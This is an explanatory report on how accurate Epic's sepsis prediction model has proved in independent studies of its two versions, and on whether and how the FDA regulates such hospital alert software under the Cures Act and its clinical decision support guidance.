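# The Epic Sepsis Model and FDA oversight of hospital prediction software

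## What did the 2021 study find, and how well does Epic's sepsis model work now?

The Epic Sepsis Model is software that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, the life-threatening organ dysfunction that can result from the body's response to an infection. Early treatment lowers the risk of death. Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company, includes the model with its electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital keeps patients' charts, orders and results. In June 2021, a team at the University of Michigan reported that the model had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at the university's hospital. Their finding became the standard example in a dispute over whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should review such tools. Epic had released a second version by the end of 2022, and researchers have since tested it at several large health systems.

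About 1.7 million US adults develop sepsis each year, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Common signs include fever, a fast heart rate and a low white blood cell count, but these also occur in other illnesses, and no single test is enough to diagnose sepsis. A program that monitors every chart at once could in principle flag a deteriorating patient before busy ward staff notice.

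### Version 1 and the Michigan test

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression, a fixed formula that adds up weighted facts from the patient's chart and converts the sum to a score from 0 to 100. Epic built it on about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The data came from three health systems and covered 2013 to 2015. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and the hospital sets the score threshold for an alert. By 2021, about 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model.

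Research on the model often uses three measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. Both depend on the score threshold for flagging a patient, since a lower threshold catches more cases but usually raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It does not depend on any one threshold.

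The Michigan team carried out an external validation, which tests a model on patients from outside the data and institutions that produced it. The team described it as the first independent validation of the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations of adults between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis, and the team counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documents and its earlier work with customers.

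| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in all, or 18% of the total. Roughly one in eight of those involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of about 12%.

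Even a correct flag is of little use if doctors are already treating the patient. The team found that 183 of the 843 had not received timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* explained that "timely" meant before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The other 660 had received on time the treatment that the alert is supposed to prompt. That works out to about 38 alerted hospitalizations (6,971 divided by 183) for each patient the alert might have helped. Press accounts often reported this result as "7%", which is 183 as a share of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, not the share of clinicians' misses that the model caught.

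### Epic's reply

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital has to do before it switches the model on. The company said the threshold was low and suited "a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net", while attending physicians and nurses would want a higher one. It also denied that the model was secret, saying that administrators at customer hospitals can see the full formula and its inputs. In the longer statement that Jercich printed, Epic cited the 183 patients in the model's defense, saying that in real-time use it would likely have identified them when staff might otherwise have missed them.

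The threshold explains less than Epic suggested. Raising it reduces false alarms, but it cannot improve the sensitivity, which was already only 33%, or change the AUROC. A threshold of six was within the range of five to eight that Epic recommended, and Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen it for the hospital's real alerts, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. In one respect, Epic was right to call the configuration hypothetical. The 2021 team excluded hospitalizations in which a live alert could have reached staff, so their 6,971 alerts are ones that the model would have raised. This exclusion was reasonable because a live alert can change the treatment that the researchers used as a benchmark.

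The stronger objection concerns what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, granted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he called a definition "based on billing codes alone" imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Hospitals generally assign these codes after discharge, and the codes do not record the hour a patient became septic. The Michigan team counted a case if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a diagnosis code plus two signs of systemic inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another.

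### Why the definition and the cut-off time change the score

A later study isolated the effect of the definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran version 2 of the model silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. They tested the same scores for the same patients, from 198,494 encounters, against three standard definitions. Under the Medicare quality-reporting definition, 1.2% of encounters involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.94. Under Sepsis-3, the most common definition in clinical research, the figures were 2.9% and 0.89. Under the CDC's surveillance definition, they were 2.0% and 0.85. Each definition identifies a somewhat different group of patients and sets a different onset time, so AUROCs from studies that use different definitions may not be comparable.

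The cut-off time matters even more for version 1. The score changes throughout a stay, and researchers usually judge a hospitalization by its highest score up to a chosen time. A later cut-off takes in more of the chart, including what staff did because they already suspected sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so the order could raise the score. The model would then seem to predict sepsis when its score partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion, a problem researchers call label leakage.

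Kamran and colleagues tested for it on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They evaluated version 1 using three cut-off times. The earliest was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they took as a sign that staff were acting on a suspicion of sepsis.

| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
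|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the middle row is close to the 0.63 found in 2021. The result in the last row is no better than guessing, and it covers the period when a warning would be most useful. In 85% of the sepsis hospitalizations, staff had begun to act before the patient met the formal criteria.

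Leakage explains only part of the drop, because there is also less information of every kind early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinician orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which is consistent with the model being affected both by the shortage of early data and by its reliance on clinicians' actions.

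Results for version 1 also varied by hospital. A research letter on nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits in Houston during 2023. Within a six-hour window, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

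### Version 2

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It replaces the fixed formula with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, and a hospital can retune it on its own past patients. The inputs that Dutta and colleagues list still include medication records and procedures, so leakage remained possible.

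The largest test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026), covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Singh and others from the 2021 team took part. All four systems had tuned the model on their own data before switching it on. The researchers defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria and discarded every score recorded after sepsis began. To compare the sites on equal terms, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

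| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts per sepsis case, 12-hour horizon | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients, which makes this the fairest comparison of the two. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. The gap between version 2's AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 and the 0.63 found in 2021 shouldn't be credited entirely to the software, because version 1 reached 0.84 at one of the four health systems without any changes.

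Part of the reason is probably that the 2021 study covered people admitted to hospital, while the newer ones include everyone seen in the emergency department. Many of those patients go home within hours and are easy to score as low risk. At Mass General Brigham, where 68% of encounters ended with the patient going home, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 overall under Sepsis-3, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

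The thresholds in the table vary considerably. A score of 14 at Michigan corresponded to a score of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients, which is called local validation.

The number of alerts per sepsis case depends on which alerts count as correct. If a score above the threshold counts only when sepsis begins within the next 12 hours, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case. If it counts whenever sepsis begins later in the same stay, the number falls to between four and eight. That may be good enough for putting a patient on a watch list, but much less so for interrupting a nurse.

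The last row of the table affects how to read the 60%. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of care unless a complete blood count is available, because early scores swing too widely. Patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count had no usable score, so the researchers left them out. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Sixty percent of the remaining 70% is about 42%, which is closer to the share of all Michigan's sepsis cases the model would have flagged in time. No prediction could have come soon enough to help some of the excluded patients, but a hospital still cannot count their cases as caught.

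Leakage is less of a problem in version 2 than it was in version 1. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no decline under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or before intravenous antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate order. Version 1's AUROC had fallen to the level of chance in the comparable test at Michigan.

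Two features of the four-system study could still make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers applied Sepsis-3 in a way that required a culture and antibiotics, so the cases exclude patients whose sepsis was never treated, whom an alert would help most. The alerts were also live, so an alert that led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics helped the patient meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the alert was then counted as correct. But sepsis rates at the four systems stayed close to their historical levels, and the AUROC was similar at Mass General Brigham, where clinicians never saw the scores. Both findings suggest that this effect of live alerts was not large.

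Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran version 2 silently, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalizations at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. When they used the usual method, which takes the peak score from each hospitalization, the AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

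They argue that the usual method is biased in the model's favor. It uses hindsight to take a septic patient's score from the hours just before onset, and it ignores that patient's earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alarm. Wong and colleagues had found higher values, 0.75 to 0.85 at a 12-hour horizon, when they judged individual scores. Local tuning may explain some of the gap. The averaging may explain more, because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay. Scoring people higher soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, therefore did not improve the model's result.

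The Tufts result also casts doubt on muting alerts, the standard remedy when there are too many. Wong and colleagues recommended muting strategies and modelled one that silences a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first. It substantially reduced the number of alerts, but those that remained were no more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They attribute the drop to early false alarms, often in patients who later become septic, each of which blocks the alert that would have come at the right time.

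Wong and colleagues tested version 2's predictions. They did not measure whether patients fared better under it, and they say its effect on deaths still needs research. Version 1 remains in wide use. In May 2025, by Epic's count, 125 health care organizations were running version 1 and 78 were running version 2. By August, version 2 had reached 95 organizations with 731 hospitals, and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

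## Is a sepsis alert a medical device under US law?

The FDA can regulate a sepsis model only if the model is a device. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device largely by its purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the FDA has long applied the definition to software. Congress narrowed the definition in 2016, and the agency and the software industry have disagreed since then about how much. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device. No court appears to have ruled on that interpretation, and hospitals run such alerts without FDA review.

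### The 2016 exclusion

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section removed five kinds of software function from the device definition, including electronic patient records and some clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. The law treats each function of a product separately, so the record-keeping part of an EHR is not a device. The book chapter *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices* notes that the exclusion for records does not cover functions meant to interpret or analyze them. To avoid being a device, a sepsis model inside an EHR therefore has to qualify under the exclusion for decision support, section 520(o)(1)(E).

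That exclusion has four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

1. Signals: the software does not process medical images, signals from laboratory-test instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. Medical information: it displays, analyzes or prints information about a patient, or general medical information such as treatment guidelines.
3. Recommendations: it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
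4. Independent review: it is meant to let the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA calls software that meets all four criteria "non-device CDS". Software for diagnosis or treatment that fails even one remains a device. Congress did not define "pattern" or "recommendations" in the section, so whether software meets the criteria can depend on how the FDA interprets those words.

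### How the FDA's reading changed

The FDA issued draft guidance on clinical decision support software in 2017 and, after comments from industry and others, a revised draft in September 2019 (Ackerman, Danzis and Kuhn, 2022, *Unpacking FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*). The final version followed in September 2022. It dropped an international framework for grading software by risk, according to Medmarc's *FDA Encountering Strong Opposition to CDS Final Guidance*.

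Two statements in the 2022 version were directly relevant to sepsis models. The FDA wrote that a risk score for a specific disease was a specific diagnostic output and so did not count as a recommendation. It also wrote that software for time-critical decisions failed the recommendation criterion. Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) objected that the agency's reading included conditions the statute does not spell out.

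At an FDA webinar in October 2022, Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said that the guidance had not turned any product into a device. He said the Cures Act had been in force since 2016 and the guidance was consistent with how the FDA had applied it. He was correct as a matter of law that the guidance had not turned products into devices, since guidance cannot change a statutory definition. But it did give developers of risk scores a written statement that the FDA considered their products devices.

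The agency revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, without first asking for public comment. Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The main change concerned software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, developers had to offer clinicians a list of options, even when only one made medical sense. The FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion in such cases if the software meets the other criteria, meaning it does not intend to enforce requirements that legally apply. The agency also deleted its statement about risk scores and gave several scores as examples of software it would not regulate.

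Under the FDA's wording of this change, software that gives a single recommendation still fails the recommendation criterion and is still a device, but the agency chooses not to regulate it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* goes further than that wording, describing the change as allowing such software to count as non-device CDS. The difference matters to developers because the FDA can withdraw its discretion, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

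Law firms also disagreed about time-critical software. Sheppard Mullin told clients in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) that the FDA had retreated from treating time pressure as a factor, leaving more software outside the device definition. Covington concluded that the agency had moved its limit on such software from the recommendation criterion to the independent-review criterion without changing its overall approach.

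The FDA's text supports Covington. The FDA writes that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet the independent-review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the recommendation. On January 29, the agency reissued the guidance to remove a leftover reference to time-critical decisions, according to the revision note in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Danielle Faruq, an FDA digital health specialist, confirmed at a March town hall that time pressure still counts under independent review, according to the FDA's transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). FDA staff had already described the limit as part of that criterion at the 2022 webinar, so the revision mostly removed a duplicate.

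The new leniency is of little help to sepsis software because the FDA's discretion covers software that fails only the recommendation criterion, and a time-critical alert also fails the independent review criterion.

### Applying the criteria to a sepsis alert

Suppose software recalculates a sepsis score from the patient's chart every 15 minutes, as version 1 of Epic's model does, and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold.

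The signals criterion is the hardest to apply. A single laboratory result or blood pressure reading in the chart is medical information, but frequent repeated measurements can form a pattern, and software that analyzes a pattern is a device. The FDA has set no fixed cut-off. Its examples give a rough idea of where the line falls:

| What the software analyzes | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters | Generally not a pattern |
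| Daily heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure from a wearable | Medical information |
| Hourly heart rate and oxygen level from the patient's chart | Pattern |
| Readings from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes | Pattern |
| A series of troponin tests (for heart damage) over 24 hours | Pattern |

The software calculates a score every 15 minutes, but staff may measure the patient less often, so the interval alone does not settle the matter. If nurses record vital signs every four hours, 16 successive scores may draw on the same set of readings. In an intensive care unit, where monitors may send readings to the chart every hour or more often, the same model looks much more like the hourly example in the table. At the 2022 webinar, O'Leary suggested thinking of a hallway conversation between clinicians. One might well mention that a patient's blood pressure is rising, but would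 not normally go through hundreds of readings. The FDA has since stopped treating what clinicians commonly discuss as decisive.

The medical-information criterion adds little difficulty. Age, diagnoses, laboratory results and occasional vital signs all qualify if accepted medical sources support their relevance to the patient's care. If the vital signs amount to a pattern, the software fails both this criterion and the signals criterion.

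The alert does fail the recommendation criterion because it points to one condition, which the FDA treats as a specific diagnostic output. A list of possible causes for the clinician to consider could pass. This failure alone might not matter in practice. Aneesh Deoras, another FDA official at the March 2026 town hall, said the agency would exercise discretion over a single risk score if it was clinically appropriate and the software met every other criterion.

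Independent review is therefore the decisive criterion. The FDA's reasoning rests on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. The agency says this tendency grows when someone has to act urgently, because they have too little time to weigh other information. Better documentation cannot fully solve that problem. Epic says it gives hospital administrators access to version 1's formula, but that is little help to a nurse who has no time to examine it.

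The FDA reaches the same result in its own example of software that analyzes patient-specific information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and sends a clinician an alarm or alert. The agency classes this software as a device because it fails the recommendation and independent-review criteria. The FDA tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion it does not mention, so this conclusion does not depend on whether vital signs form a pattern.

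In another pair of examples, the FDA will exercise discretion over software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It will regulate the same software if the prediction covers the next 24 hours. Deoras explained that the 24-hour version fails the independent-review criterion because the clinician lacks time to consider the basis for the prediction.

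He added that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails, and that neither an alert nor use in acute care automatically makes software a device. A sepsis score that doctors consult on a patient list during rounds would therefore have a stronger case for discretion than one that pages a nurse. The FDA has not classified such a display, however, and its developer would struggle to argue that the decision can wait, because the purpose of predicting sepsis is to start treatment early.

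### Why such alerts can run without FDA review

The FDA's guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind developers or hospitals. They must follow the statute, but a developer that interprets it differently from the FDA can keep selling its software until the agency acts. If the dispute reached court, the FDA would have to defend its interpretation of the statute and could not rely on the guidance alone.

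The FDA also chooses which violations to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Private parties cannot sue to enforce the Act. So if the FDA does nothing about an unauthorized sepsis alert, a patient or a competitor can do little to force it to act.

The FDA has announced enforcement discretion for some single recommendations, but not for sepsis alerts. It lists sepsis alerts among the functions on which it intends to focus its oversight, so a vendor that sells such an alert without authorization runs a legal risk even if the agency takes no action for years.

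There appears to be no public record that Epic has sought or received FDA authorization for version 1 or version 2, or that the FDA has taken enforcement action against any EHR vendor over a sepsis model. Epic could have applied, or the agency could have raised the matter, without a public record, because the FDA generally keeps pending applications confidential and can deal with companies privately. The agency's database has a category for software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis, as an entry in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* shows, and the FDA authorized the first such tool in 2024. MedTech Dive reported at the time that hospitals were already using sepsis tools the agency had not reviewed.

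### The industry's case against the FDA's reading

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, asked the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the 2022 guidance, arguing that the agency had exceeded its statutory authority (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, filed the petition for the coalition. The group wanted the FDA to accept that software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment without becoming a device. It also wanted the agency to stop treating software as a device merely because a decision was urgent, MedTech Dive reported. The coalition accused the FDA of an "end run around" the Cures Act, in a passage reproduced in the firm's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Industry Group Petitions FDA to Withdraw CDS*.

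Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition for the guidance's withdrawal, on First Amendment grounds, according to BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*. In April 2024, Senator Bill Cassidy said that the guidance departed unacceptably from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

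*FDA, industry coalition still at odds over September 2022 CDS final guidance* (McCarty, 2023) reports that the coalition was still trying to get a response from the FDA four months after filing its petition. No formal answer appears to be public. The 2026 revision gave the industry part of what it wanted on single recommendations, through enforcement discretion, but kept the time-critical limit.

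The industry has the better argument on single recommendations. As Covington notes, the FDA seemed to rely heavily on the plural "recommendations" in the statute. But under federal law, plural words include the singular unless the context indicates otherwise. Requiring a list is also odd when only one treatment is appropriate.

The FDA's position on urgent decisions has firmer support in the statute. Congress required the software to be intended to let a professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and a person with no time to do so will probably rely on the output. The industry can reply that Congress set no time limit, and that a doctor could study how a model works before receiving an alert. Cooley adds that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their practice, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper published by an aeronautics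 institute. The concern is plausible, but that paper is weak evidence for a rule about hospital software.

A court choosing between these readings would now give less weight to the FDA's view. From 1984, the *Chevron* doctrine required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves, though an agency's reasoning may still persuade them. The change gives the industry limited help, because courts had rarely deferred that much to informal guidance. It would matter more if the FDA tried to write its reading into a formal regulation.

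The FDA might keep its authority over sepsis alerts even if it lost in court. Under section 520(o)(3), the Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring excluded software back within the device definition after finding that it "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must publish the finding and the evidence for it, take public comment and issue a final order. The studies of Epic's model would supply only part of that evidence, because they counted missed cases and false alarms but did not measure harm to patients. No Secretary appears to have used this power.

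### Tools that hospitals build or adapt

The FDA's authority is less certain when a hospital writes its own sepsis model. The Act protects a practitioner's freedom to prescribe or use a legally marketed device for any condition. A doctor may therefore use an authorized device for an unapproved purpose, but this clause does not make an unauthorized device lawful. The clause is the basis for the common statement that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, which O'Leary repeated at the 2022 webinar, but it is narrower than that statement suggests.

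Under a separate provision, licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice do not have to register with the FDA as manufacturers. They are also exempt from the usual duty to notify the agency before marketing a device, because that duty applies only to those who must register. Their products can still be devices under the law.

The scope of this exemption is unclear. When a Harvard clinician asked at the webinar about a risk score built with his own machine-learning model, O'Leary referred him to an FDA policy on tools that clinicians make for their own practice or practice group. A doctor who writes a model for a small group fits that description. A hospital system that installs a model for thousands of clinicians fits it less well, and a system that supplies its model to other hospitals probably does not fit it at all.

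A hospital that retunes version 2 on its own patients' data is using a feature that Epic supplies, so Epic probably remains responsible for the product. If the hospital adds its own inputs or uses the score for a purpose Epic did not intend, it has a weaker claim to be only a user.

A hospital whose staff build and use their own model could also argue that the model is part of a professional service, citing a ruling on laboratory-developed tests. A laboratory designs and runs these tests itself and does not sell them as kits. In March 2025, a federal district court in Texas held that the tests are professional services, not devices, and struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated them as devices. The FDA did not appeal and later withdrew the rule.

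The ruling applies to software only by analogy. It does not bind other courts, and the judge relied partly on a separate federal law governing laboratories, which has no equivalent for hospital prediction software. The Cures Act also weakens the analogy, because Congress would not have needed to exclude certain software functions from the device definition if software could never be a device. The analogy is weakest for Epic, which supplies one product to hundreds of hospitals rather than treating its own patients as a hospital does.

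## Should the FDA review hospital prediction tools before they are used?

The FDA considers an urgent sepsis alert a device, yet hospitals use such alerts without the agency's review. Supporters of wider review say hospitals cannot be expected to test every model they install. Opponents say testing before release would delay useful software and reveal little about how a model performs at a particular hospital.

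### What the critics asked for

The 2021 Michigan study became an argument for FDA review, although its authors asked for other changes as well as regulation. The University of Michigan reported that Singh called for more regulatory oversight of clinical software. He also wanted more open-source models, which hospitals could test easily and turn off if they did not help. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) reported that Andrew Wong, the study's first author, urged hospitals to test prediction models on their own patients before deciding whether to use them.

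*The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), an editorial published with the study, called for external validation of proprietary models before their widespread use. The three physicians wanted health systems to support data scientists to evaluate models locally, Fierce Healthcare reported. If hospitals could not test a complex machine-learning model, which the editorial warned might happen, its developers would have to publish its inputs, its accuracy and the settings in which they had measured that accuracy, or provide code and data on request. The editorial also favored open-access models over "black box" products, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021). These demands apply to hospitals and developers, not the FDA.

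Later critics doubted that bringing more software under the FDA's existing rules would be enough. In *Analysis of devices authorized by the FDA for clinical decision support* (2023), Lee, Moffett and colleagues, including Gary Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania, noted that the 2022 guidance would bring most tools for critical illness under regulation. But they questioned whether device rules that predate modern machine learning could ensure that these tools were safe and effective. Habib and Cary Gross made a similar complaint that year in a commentary titled *FDA Regulations of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Devices Fall Short*.

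Calls for "FDA oversight" often merge three separate demands: enforcing the existing law, extending it, and requiring tests after deployment.

If the FDA's interpretation of the law is correct, it could regulate Epic's alert through enforcement alone. Corso, Kim and colleagues argue in *Bridging the gap* that ambiguous rules and light enforcement let hospitals keep using software they know falls under FDA oversight. They propose public disclosure of decision support software, structured talks between industry and the FDA, and updated guidance.

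Extending the law matters most for models that hospitals develop themselves. The editorial *A bold first toe into the uncharted waters* notes that there are no federal regulatory standards for them. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) says that internally developed models and generative AI assistants often fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

A model can also become less accurate after deployment as patients and treatment practices change, and continued testing addresses that problem. No formal system monitors Epic's tool across hospitals, and no rule requires central reporting when faulty AI leads to poor care, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Congress could require such monitoring whether or not the FDA reviews products before release.

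### Can hospitals check the tools themselves?

The best national figures come from *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 79% got models from their EHR supplier, 61% said they had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had done so for bias.

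Most hospitals that use models report checking them in some way, but a large minority do not. These figures are self-reported and do not show how thorough the checks were. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to evaluate their models, which suggests that money and staff partly explain the difference.

Robert Califf, the FDA commissioner from 2022 to January 2025, said in 2024 that he did not believe a single US health system was capable of validating an AI algorithm in clinical use. Teams at Michigan, Mass General Brigham, Tufts and Houston's county hospitals have measured the accuracy of Epic's model, so he was wrong if that counts as validation. He was closer to the truth if validation means continuously tracking how an algorithm affects patients, since even the four health systems that jointly tested version 2 did not measure whether it reduced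 deaths.

Small hospitals also see too few sepsis cases in a year to measure a model's accuracy precisely, and hiring more staff would not change that. Suppose a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a year and its model truly catches 60% of them. By chance alone, the sensitivity measured in one year could range from about 46% to 74% (the 95% range). With the 2,552 cases in the Michigan study, the same range would be about 58% to 62%. A small hospital would need years of data, or would have to pool its cases with other hospitals, to tell a mediocre model from a good one.

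Hospitals that can test a model may still lack a reason to do so, because each one pays the full cost of its own study while every other customer benefits from the published result. Epic released version 1 in 2018, according to Wong and colleagues, and no independent test seems to have appeared until the Michigan study three years later. That delay is better evidence that testing should be required than that hospitals are unable to do it.

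### What FDA review involved for one sepsis tool

In April 2024, the FDA authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo pathway, which is for new types of device that pose low to moderate risk. The software combines 22 measurements, including vital signs, routine laboratory results and two blood markers of inflammation. It places a patient in one of four risk groups for having or developing sepsis within 24 hours.

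Bhargava and colleagues described the supporting research in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (2024). They used data from 3,457 patients: 2,366 to build the model, 393 for internal validation and 698 for external validation. The AUROC was 0.80 in internal validation and 0.81 in external validation.

The FDA limited the score to patients in whom a clinician already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture, and the clinician must consider the score alongside other information. The agency also set special controls, which are binding requirements for devices of this type. A later sepsis tool can use the 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

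These limits make the ImmunoScore a different product from Epic's model, which scores nearly everyone in the hospital and is meant to raise the first suspicion of sepsis. The ImmunoScore's 0.81 can't be compared with the 0.82 that version 2 of Epic's model achieved at Michigan, because the ImmunoScore's patients already looked infected.

The review established that the ImmunoScore was reasonably accurate. The supporting research was observational and did not test whether patients fared better when doctors saw the score. Such testing is rare for AI devices. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that, of more than 1,300 the FDA has authorized, only three had been tested for whether they improved patients' health. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites an earlier review of 903 devices authorized up to August 2024, which found no clinical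 performance study for 24% of them. Only 2% of the studies it did find were randomized trials.

Many of these devices process medical images, and software that only measures an organ on a scan may not need an outcome trial. A sepsis alert needs one more, because its value depends on whether staff respond and whether their response helps. Davey Smith, an infectious disease specialist at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), wants proof that AI tools improve patient outcomes before hospitals widely adopt them, DAIC (2024) reported. That standard is much higher than the one the ImmunoScore met.

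### The case against review before use

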